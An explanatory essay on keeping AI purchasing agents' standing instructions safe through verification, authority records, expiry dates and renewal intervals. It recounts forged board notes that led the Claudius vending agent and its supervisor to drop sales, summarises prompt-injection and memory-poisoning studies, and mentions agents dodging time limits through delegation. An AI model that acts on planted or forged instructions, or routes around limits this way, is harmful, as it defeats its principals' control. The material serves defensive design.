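A false claim that stops the agent could do serious harm, even though the agent does nothing that the manager hadn't authorised. *Ghost in the Context* (2026), which studies how rules get lost or altered in the text a model receives, treats weakening a rule as a security failure and tightening one as a loss of useful work. That ranking is reasonable for an order of boxes, but for the clinic's insulin order, a false message that the patient has changed treatment could do far more harm than one that raises the spending limit.

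In late 2025, a journalist used forged documents to remove a check on an AI agent and stop its for-profit sales. Anthropic and a startup called Andon Labs had put the agent, Claudius, in charge of a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, with instructions to make a profit. A second agent, Seymour Cash, supervised it. According to the newspaper's account, republished by To Vima, a reporter showed Claudius a PDF that supposedly proved the company's mission included fun for the newspaper's staff, along with fake notes of a board meeting at which the board had suspended all for-profit sales and Seymour's power to approve decisions. Claudius told Seymour, which eventually accepted the changes, and everything in the machine became free.

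In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an employee claimed, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the supervising agent. Claudius believed this and ended up announcing that a member of staff called Mihir was the new chief executive. Seymour, the supervising agent, was generally little use as a second opinion, because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. These models are now old, and Anthropic told the newspaper that the vending machine's model had fewer guardrails than those it offers to customers.

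### Why the weakness comes with the ability

An agent usually learns that a supplier has closed from an email or a web page, and outsiders can write to both. They don't need access to the conversation between the manager and the agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that they only have to place text where the agent will read it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection when the text contains instructions meant to take control of the agent.

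Part of the difficulty is that a language model receives its user's request and any retrieved text as a single stream. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) says there is no reliable way to mark part of that stream as commands and the rest as data.

Stopping agents from mistaking data for commands would not be enough, because what an agent reads can also distort its judgement. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two errors. It credits a system called CaMeL with fully preventing the first, because CaMeL works out which tools to use from the user's request alone. CaMeL doesn't prevent the second, because "S has closed" is a statement, and the agent has to take statements into account to make sensible decisions.

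Qu and colleagues give a condition for sound judgement. If *q* is the user's request, *d* the data the agent reads and *J* its decision, then adding irrelevant text δ to the data should change nothing:

J(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = J(*q*, *d*)

The condition works well for the example of a research paper that praises itself to influence an AI reviewer, because the praise is irrelevant to the paper's quality. A closure notice is harder to classify because it should change the agent's decision only if it is true, and a false notice can have the same wording as a true one. If closure notices could never influence the agent, it would ignore genuine ones too.

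The agent therefore needs evidence from outside the message. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly argues that filtering out the more developed malicious text amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It concludes that developers should also limit what a deceived agent can do.

### How often agents act on planted text

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the recent tests, a public competition in which 464 people tried about 272,000 times to make 13 models do something harmful without revealing it to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this type, not a real-world rate, because the contestants could read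 the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for.

Later models did better, though the gaps between companies were large. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5's failure rate as 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in a separate set of 129 tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent.

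The 15-attempt figures matter more for a standing instruction, because an outsider can try again every week. If the odds stayed the same over 52 weekly attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 7% for Opus 5 and 54% for Sol.

A false claim that fools an agent once can keep affecting it if the agent stores the claim in memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely presents forwarding invoices to an outside address as the user's preference. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the preference could leak every invoice from then on. The researchers planted one text in something the agent read, then gave the agent further tasks in new sessions. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the text affected at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used. When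 another model had refined the text for each system, the range was 30.1% to 71.0%.

The agents also copied the false information into their records of later work. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such memories can make an instruction look like an established practice. Doyle's truth maintenance system was designed to rule out this kind of circular support. If the purchasing agent pays the new account once and records the payment, the record may look like a reason to pay it again.

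In *Bad Memory* (2026), some agents refused to carry out a planted instruction but left it in their memory files, where a later session or a weaker model might follow it. *MemPoison* (2026) started with already corrupted memories and found that they shifted ten agents' responses towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Memories from tools or other agents did more damage than those from the user.

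Planted text can also make an agent complete fewer tasks. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average, and that GPT-4o-mini, an old model, completed 62.6% of its tasks under attack compared with 77.5% normally.

None of these percentages measures how often agents are fooled by false notices that an instruction has lapsed. Most of the tests count an attack as successful when the agent carries out a planted instruction, but a false notice may contain only a claim, which could make it harder to recognise. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) found that fabricated evidence substantially changed the advice models then gave. A message can also mention the closure as if it were already known, and models in the STALE tests often accepted false premises of that kind.

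### Defences and their costs

Training has made models harder to mislead, but OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). More training of the same kind may not help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may be the same attack repeated many times. The company therefore also needs defences that work when the model believes the email.

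One defence is to separate what the agent has observed from what someone has told it. The agent should write "an email of 4 June claims that S has closed" in its notes, not "S has closed". It can then compare the claim with its own records, which may show that S accepted last Friday's order and delivered it on Monday. This requires extra record-keeping and some delay, since S may have closed on Tuesday and the agent still has to check. The agent must also keep the label when it summarises its notes. Some of the agents in *Bad Memory* did the opposite and moved risky instructions into more trusted files.

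The company can also require the principal's authority to withdraw or change an instruction, in line with the Model Spec's rule that tool output has no authority. But someone who forges board notes is trying to fake that authority, so it is safer to have a separate program check for it in a record that outsiders can't edit. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested such a program on 112 scripted operations whose approval was out of date, for example because somebody had revoked it. Relying on the original approval stopped none, while checking the current record just before each action stopped all 112. In 32 other cases, where the approval was still valid or the agent had obtained fresh evidence, the work went ahead.

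Leaving this check to the agent is less reliable. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gave agents a tool for looking up whether their authority had changed, and most models used it in no more than half of their runs.

A record of authority takes effort to maintain, and it becomes misleading if the manager leaves and nobody updates it. It also doesn't show whether the facts behind an instruction still hold. If S really has closed, the manager's instruction to buy from S is still officially in force, but the agent can't carry it out.

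The agent can check a fact through a channel it knew about beforehand. For example, it could ring S on the number in last year's contract rather than the one in the email. This takes somebody's time, and the old number may be out of date for innocent reasons. If nobody answers, the agent has learned little, because S may have closed or may just be busy.

Instructions that arrive through a familiar channel can still be unsafe. In an example from the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on their company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page, which now lists ordinary policies alongside instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the model to point out that these steps contradict normal security practice and ask the user to confirm them before changing anything.

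The user had chosen the wiki as a channel, so it didn't help that the agent knew the channel beforehand. The model had a sign that something was wrong only because the false instructions were so strange. If the attacker had only replaced S's account number on a page of supplier details, nothing would have looked wrong. So for a change like this, the agent should confirm the new number through a second channel that the same attacker is unlikely to control.

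Finally, the agent can pause in response to an unverified claim but never take a new action, because it may do less than its permission allows but not more. It would hold Friday's order and ask the manager, without paying the new account. This limits the damage from the first two aims in the table but makes the third easy to achieve. At £200 a pause, someone who sent a false notice every week could cost the company £10,400 a year. The company can reduce this loss by keeping such pauses short and not letting repeated messages extend them. Even a short pause is dangerous for the insulin order, so there the agent should respond to an unverified claim only by asking about it.

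Human approval is another option. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", an agent needs a human in the loop if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The purchasing agent does all three. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes a review of 100 agents, in which 98% had a similar combination and 38% completed irreversible actions before any monitoring was likely to respond. An alert after the payment may therefore be too late. There would be little point in a standing instruction if the manager had to approve every box order. Requiring approval only for payments to a new account would take much less of the manager's time, because genuine suppliers rarely change accounts.

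### How likely a notice is to be genuine

Suppose that, out of every 1,000 orders, one brings a genuine notice that the supplier has closed or moved, and two bring a false one. An agent that believed every notice without considering its contents would be right only one time in three.

Now suppose the agent has a check that 99% of genuine notices pass, along with 2% of false ones. Over 100,000 orders, there would be 100 genuine notices and 200 false ones. About 99 genuine and 4 false notices would pass, so the chance that a notice is genuine once it has passed is

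99 / (99 + 4) ≈ 96%

A second check of the same quality would raise this to about 99.9% if the two checks were independent, but they often aren't. Someone who has broken into S's email account can answer a confirmation email as easily as send the original notice.

The 96% also depends on how many false notices there are. If criminals learned that companies were using agents like this one and sent 50 false notices per 1,000 orders instead of two, the same check would let through about as many false notices as genuine ones. A company that tested its check last year may therefore be wrongly assuming that the rate of false notices hasn't changed.

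### The price of strict checks

The company could use a stricter check, but some genuine notices would then fail too. Suppose it passes only 80% of genuine notices and 0.1% of false ones:

| Over 100,000 orders | Original check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine notices accepted, out of 100 | 99 | 80 |
| False notices accepted, out of 200 | 4 | 0.2 on average |
| Chance that an accepted notice is genuine | 96% | 99.8% |

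If each false notice that passes costs one payment of £2,560, the stricter check saves £9,728. But it also rejects 19 more genuine notices, so it is worth using only if each of those rejections costs less than £512. If the agent typically pays the wrong account for four weeks before anyone notices, the threshold rises to £2,048. The stricter check is probably the better choice for a company that can easily buy boxes elsewhere, but it may not be for one that would have to stop shipping.

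Anthropic found a mild version of this trade-off with its shop. One of its most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching a product before quoting a price and delivery time. Prices tended to rise and waits tended to get longer, but both were more realistic.

Agents can also be too slow to accept a real change. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems with a revoked company policy and its replacement. None enforced the revocation by default. They kept returning the old policy, often ahead of the new one, and agents acted on it. Shen and colleagues built a guard that keeps revoked records from reaching the agent. Such a guard would have to check who issued each revocation, or an outsider could forge one to hide a policy that was still in force.

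## Stating assumptions, expiry dates and check-ins in advance

The manager can spare the purchasing agent much of this guesswork when first giving the instruction. The manager knows what the boxes are for, what would make them unnecessary and who else could answer a question, and could write this down in a few minutes. A fuller version of the box order might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
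| Instruction | Every Friday, order enough boxes from supplier S to bring the warehouse to 500. |
| Purpose | Storing stock (200 boxes) and shipping to customers (300). The company chose S to settle a dispute, not for its price. |
| Main assumptions | The warehouse will stay open for at least a month after each order. The company will use about 300 boxes a week. |
| Signs of failure | Any message about the lease, a closure or a move. Fewer than 150 boxes used in each of three weeks running. |
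| Expiry | Seven weeks after the manager last renewed the instruction. |
| Spending limit | £4,000 a week and £28,000 between renewals, counting duty and delivery. |
| Check-in triggers | Any sign of failure, a change in S's bank details, or a total cost above £9 a box. |
| Fallback | If nobody answers by noon on Friday, order no more than 100 boxes. |
| Contact | The purchasing manager, then the warehouse supervisor, who may suspend orders but not increase them. |

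Knowing the instruction's purpose helps the agent respond to changes that nobody listed, such as storage ending at the warehouse or supplier T cutting its price.

The agent can't observe that the warehouse will still be open in a month, but it can notice an email about the lease. The list of signs connects the two in advance, so the agent doesn't have to make the connection while it is busy buying boxes. (In AGNI's tests, telling agents what had changed recovered most of the success they had lost, though those agents learned of an actual change, not a possible one.)

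An expiry date guards against failures that produce no sign. If everything else fails, the spending limit caps the loss at £28,000 before somebody looks at the order again, instead of £208,000 over a year. It also counts import duty, which the original limit left out.

Some check-in triggers, such as a change in S's bank details, guard against fraud rather than outdated instructions. If nobody replies, the agent follows the fallback, which only ever allows it to do less than usual. Contacts are listed by job title, so when the manager leaves, the agent's questions go to the successor.

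### Finding the assumptions that matter

The hardest field to fill in is the main assumptions, because the manager may never have thought about the most important ones. RAND, an American research institute, worked on this problem for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planning for a single likely future had become risky. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe the resulting method, which has five steps:

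1. Find the plan's important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would significantly change the plan.
2. Pick out the ones that a plausible event could overturn during the period the plan covers.
3. For each of these, choose a signpost, which is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable the assumption is.
4. Choose shaping actions, which influence whether the assumption holds.
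5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

In a later book, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar calls the important assumptions "load-bearing" and illustrates the method with a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan depends on good weather, so a forecast of rain is a signpost. Booking the table is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour beforehand whether one could borrow their car if one's own breaks down is a hedging action. For the box order, the manager could shape an assumption by agreeing a fixed price with S, and hedge by getting S to accept returns.

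The first step is close to the test for an implicit precondition. As a starting point, Dewar and colleagues recommend looking at the choices in a plan and asking what each implies about the world. An army that stresses offensive operations must believe something about its future enemies that makes attack the better choice. A promise to produce excellent soldiers implies much less, because no army would aim for bad ones. In the box order, the choices are S, Fridays and the number 500. Asking why the order is for 500 leads the manager to sales, and asking why the boxes go to this warehouse leads to the lease.

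The second step shows why an expiry date makes the other fields easier to write. Without a time horizon, Dewar and colleagues point out, every assumption is vulnerable. If the instruction runs for seven weeks and the lease for another two years, the manager only has to consider the lease ending early. If the instruction has no end date, the manager also has to consider what happens when the lease runs out.

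A signpost should be unambiguous and shouldn't come from a deliberate attempt to mislead. The landlord's email meets neither standard very well, because the company might renew the lease elsewhere or the email might be forged. So when the agent finds a sign of failure in the record, it asks about it instead of cancelling the order.

In the Army's case, the researchers read planning documents, interviewed the people who had written them and agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. In a sample of nine that Dewar and colleagues published, only the implicit ones were arguably important by their definition. One was that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective, and the plan didn't discuss what to do if they weren't. This is a single case, and the researchers judged importance themselves, but it suggests that a manager who writes down only the assumptions that come to mind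 may miss the important ones.

There is little other evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove the value of a planning method, and they judge it by whether planners find it useful. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans in late 2000 seemed to assume that the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was surprised to hear this and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

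Because of the qualification problem, no list of assumptions is complete, and no one can know when it includes all the important ones. Dewar suggests showing the list to someone new with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", since an outsider may add something obvious. The same caveat belongs in the agent's record. Without it, an agent might conclude that import duties don't matter because the manager listed the lease but not the duties.

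The full method would cost far more than a few orders of boxes. A manager could do a small version by listing what changes would make each choice in the instruction wrong, then asking the warehouse supervisor to add to the list. The agent could also draft the list for the manager to correct, although a draft that looks thorough may discourage the manager from thinking of anything else.

### Permissions that lapse by themselves

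Computer scientists use expiry dates to deal with copies of files that may go out of date. A workstation runs faster if it keeps its own copy of a file instead of fetching it from a server each time, but somebody may change the original. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed giving the workstation a lease, which they define as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. With a ten-second lease, it works like this:

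1. The workstation fetches the file, and the server grants the lease along with it.
2. If the workstation needs the file again five seconds later, it uses its copy without asking.
3. After ten seconds, it has to extend the lease before using the copy. If the file has changed, it gets the new version.
4. If somebody wants to change the file during the lease, the server first asks every leaseholder for approval. A holder that approves discards its copy.
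5. If the server can't reach a leaseholder, it waits until the lease runs out and then makes the change.

The last step is the most useful one for standing instructions because a lease ends even if the manager forgets about it or can't reach the agent. Either problem would leave an ordinary instruction in force.

A lease of zero seconds means asking every time, as when a manager must approve every order, while an endless lease means never asking, as with an ordinary standing instruction. The prototype of Andrew, an earlier file system, checked every time. The revised version effectively used endless leases, so it could no longer guarantee that copies were current after a communication failure.

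Gray and Cheriton calculated how much of the benefit a short lease provides. If a workstation reads a file *R* times a second and a lease lasts *t* seconds, each request covers the read that prompted it and about *Rt* more. For a file that nobody else is using, the number of messages, as a share of the number with no lease, is therefore

1 / (1 + *Rt*)

In their measurements *R* was 0.864, so a ten-second lease cuts messages to about 10% and a thirty-second lease to about 4%. They judged around ten seconds a good choice because longer leases saved few additional messages and made other users wait longer when a workstation failed.

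Leases also help when the person in charge changes. A server that restarts after a crash may have lost its record of which leases it granted. It only needs to have stored the longest term it ever allowed, and to wait that long before changing any files. By then, all the old leases will have expired. Similarly, if no instruction in a company can run for more than seven weeks without renewal, a new purchasing manager knows that seven weeks after starting, they will have personally renewed every instruction still in force.

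One important difference is that the server controls every change to the file, while the manager doesn't control the landlord. The workstation can therefore be certain that its copy is current while a lease lasts. But an instruction that is valid for seven weeks can lose its purpose in the second, so the agent still has to watch for signs that this has happened.

### Timers on spacecraft

Spacecraft have a timer for the opposite problem, in which the agent is still working but can no longer receive instructions from its principal. This command-loss timer restarts every time the spacecraft receives a valid command from Earth. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft follows stored steps to regain contact, such as switching to a backup receiver, in case its own equipment is at fault.

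In April 1978, NASA's engineers were busy with a fault on Voyager 1 and neglected to send commands to its twin, Voyager 2. After a week without commands, a timer on Voyager 2 ran out and the spacecraft switched to its backup receiver, which turned out to be defective. About 12 hours later, it switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good. The engineers could not get through until the timer ran out again a week later and returned the spacecraft to the backup. They learned to transmit at exactly the frequency the backup could pick up, and Voyager 2 has used that receiver ever since.

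The first switch was a false alarm, triggered because people had forgotten to send a message. Timers on standing instructions will produce many false alarms too, since managers also forget. But when the main receiver did fail, the same timer saved the mission.

A command-loss timer also differs from a lease in what happens when it expires. A workstation stops using its copy of the file when the lease expires, but a spacecraft that simply stopped would be lost, so it tries to restore contact. The purchasing agent should likewise try to reach the manager, then the supervisor, when its seven weeks end.

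### Time limits in agent products

OpenAI's Model Spec describes something close to an instruction record. Under the 2025 version, an agent and its user should agree on a scope of autonomy, preferably in a semi-structured form such as a ScopeOfAutonomy record. For the box order, its five fields might contain:

| Field | Entry for the box order |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | The stock count, the company's email and S's ordering site |
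| latest_time | Seven weeks from today |
| max_cost | £28,000 |
| tool_constraints | Buy only from S, and spend at most £4,000 a week |
| additional_details | The purpose, the assumptions and the signs of failure |

Every scope must include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London. Before starting, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to complete the bookings. Clubic reports that the October 2026 version keeps both figures.

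The platform can enforce the first four fields, because an ordinary program can compare a date with the clock or a price with a limit. It can't enforce an assumption such as "the warehouse will stay open", which has to go in the free text for the model to interpret. The record therefore helps limit how long an outdated instruction lasts and what it costs, but it is less useful for detecting that the instruction is outdated.

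An agent could also undermine a time limit by handing the work to something that continues past the limit. If the purchasing agent set up a weekly delivery on S's website in the sixth week, the boxes would keep coming after the instruction expired. The 2025 version partly addresses this by requiring sub-agents and third parties to work under the same scope and respect requests to stop. According to thezvi, the 2026 version adds that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

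It is unclear whether any deployed product keeps such a record with a compulsory timer. The ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, lets an agent find things to buy, but Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the user must approve each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint. In Gray and Cheriton's terms, this is a lease of zero seconds. The Insider's *OpenAI запустила ChatGPT Wallet* explains that the payment system then replaces the card details with a token that has its own expiry date, so the expiry date applies to the means of payment for one approved purchase. OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases completely by setting spending limits, categories and time periods in advance.

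Since early 2026, repeating tasks that a user sets up within a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, have deleted themselves after a few days. This limits how long a forgotten task can run.

Payment companies have also built expiry into agents' permissions. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. Users sign a mandate for the exact basket of goods if they are present for the purchase, or an "intent mandate" beforehand if they won't be, for example to buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. In the first version, an intent mandate contains a description of what the user wants and an expiry time. It can also restrict the purchase to certain sellers or products and require that it be refundable. The signature lets a seller check that the user gave the permission.

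AP2 would stop the purchasing agent from using a mandate from last year, and would make it harder for an outsider to forge one. But a valid signature proves only that the manager wanted the boxes when signing. If the company decided a week later to close the warehouse, the order would still pass every check until the mandate expired, so the expiry date matters a great deal.

### How long an instruction should last

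Short terms take up the manager's time, and long ones let an outdated instruction stay in force. The agent faced the same trade-off when deciding how often to check for an import duty, but here a person reviews the whole instruction.

Let *r* be the chance that an implicit precondition fails in any week, *h* the weekly cost of following the instruction after that, and *c* the cost of a renewal. If the manager renews every *T* weeks:

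1. Renewals cost *c*/*T* a week.
2. The chance that something fails between two renewals is about *rT*.
3. A failure comes halfway through the period on average, so the agent follows a stale instruction for about *T*/2 weeks, at a cost of *hT*/2.
4. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives *rhT*²/2 for each period, or *rhT*/2 a week.

The total weekly cost is therefore

*c*/*T* + *rhT*/2

It is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

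*T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*))

Stock controllers use a formula of the same shape to decide how many items to order at a time.

Suppose *r* is 0.01 and a renewal takes £25 worth of the manager's time. S accepts returns, so an unneeded order costs only £100 in fees and handling. The best interval is then √50 weeks, or about seven weeks.

| Weeks between renewals | Renewals, per week | Outdated orders, per week | Total |
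|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £25.00 | £0.50 | £25.50 |
| 4 | £6.25 | £2.00 | £8.25 |
| 7 | £3.57 | £3.50 | £7.07 |
| 14 | £1.79 | £7.00 | £8.79 |
| 52 | £0.48 | £26.00 | £26.48 |

The interval doesn't need to be exact, because renewing twice as often as necessary, or half as often, raises the total by only about 25%. This helps because nobody knows *r* precisely. A manager can estimate it by judging how likely the order is to still make sense in a year. A 60% chance corresponds to a failure rate of about 1% a week.

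The formula assumes that *rT* is small, so that the chance of a failure grows in proportion to time. At seven weeks this approximation makes almost no difference, since an exact calculation gives a best interval of 7.2 weeks. At 52 weeks the formula overstates the cost by about £4 a week. It also assumes that failures are equally likely in every week. If the manager knows that the board will decide the warehouse's future on 1 March, the instruction should expire just after that date, whatever the formula gives.

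The result also depends heavily on *h*. If S doesn't accept returns, each unneeded order wastes £2,560 and the best interval falls to 1.4 weeks, at which point the manager might as well place the orders in person. If the signs of failure let the agent catch nine out of ten failures immediately, only one in ten has to wait for a renewal, so *r* in the formula drops to 0.001 and the interval rises to 4.4 weeks.

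### Renewals that nobody reads

The formula also assumes that the manager will notice at renewal whenever the instruction is out of date. A manager who sees the same request every few weeks may press "renew" without checking.

People often approve things without reading them. In a 2012 study of Android users, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's list of permissions while installing it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so measuring carelessness would require knowing how often people approve requests they should refuse.

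Let *d* be the chance that a renewal catches a stale instruction. The agent then follows the instruction for half a period before the first renewal, and for 1/*d* − 1 further periods on average. The weekly cost becomes

*c*/*T* + *rhT*(1/*d* − 1/2)

With the earlier figures, if the manager catches only half of the stale instructions, the best interval falls from seven weeks to about four. This assumes that the catch rate doesn't depend on the interval, but frequent renewals may make the manager careless. If the manager catches half of the stale instructions when renewing every four weeks but 90% when renewing every eight, then renewing every eight weeks is better, because it costs £8.01 a week instead of £12.25.

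The agent can also make its request harder to approve without thinking. A manager might automatically say yes to "Renew the box order?" A more useful message would be: "In seven weeks I have bought 2,240 boxes for £17,920. Two emails mention the lease on Unit 4. Until what date do you expect to use the warehouse?" The manager can't answer this with a single click, and the question is about the assumption most likely to have failed.

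Gray and Cheriton recommend that a workstation extend all its leases in one request, which saves messages. If an agent similarly sent its manager a list of forty instructions with a "renew all" button, few managers would read the whole list. It would be safer to require a separate answer for any instruction on the list that costs a lot or has shown a sign of failure.

A company could measure *d* by occasionally adding to the manager's list an instruction that has obviously ended and can no longer trigger any action. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners are paying attention. If the manager renews four out of ten such entries, the company knows that the manager catches only about 60% of the obvious cases, and probably a smaller share of the subtle ones.

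### When expiry stops something vital

With an expiry date, an instruction that is still needed may run out while the manager is ill or on holiday. If this happens at one renewal in ten, and a missed delivery of boxes costs £200, each renewal costs an extra £20 on average. Adding this to *c* lengthens the best interval from about seven weeks to nine and a half.

The formula gives an absurd result for the clinic's insulin order. On the earlier figures, a needless delivery wastes £100 a month (about £23 a week), and leaving a patient without insulin counts as £50,000 of harm. A one-in-ten chance of a missed renewal adds £5,000 to the expected cost of each renewal, so the formula recommends renewing about once every four years, even though a patient's treatment could change several times in that period. The clinic should change what happens when nobody renews, rather than the length of the term.

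One way to do this is to give the instruction two dates. On the first, the agent asks for a renewal but keeps ordering. If the doctor doesn't reply within a few days, the agent tries the nurse and then the pharmacist. On the second date, perhaps a month later, its permission to order ends. This is compatible with the compulsory timer in the Model Spec if the timer runs to the second date. If each of the three people has an independent one-in-ten chance of missing the request, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. The extra cost then falls to £50 a renewal, and the best interval between renewals falls to about six months.

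However, all three could miss it for the same reason, such as being away over Christmas or the clinic's email being down. The clinic therefore also needs someone whose job is to take over the order on the second date, and whom the agent can reach without email.
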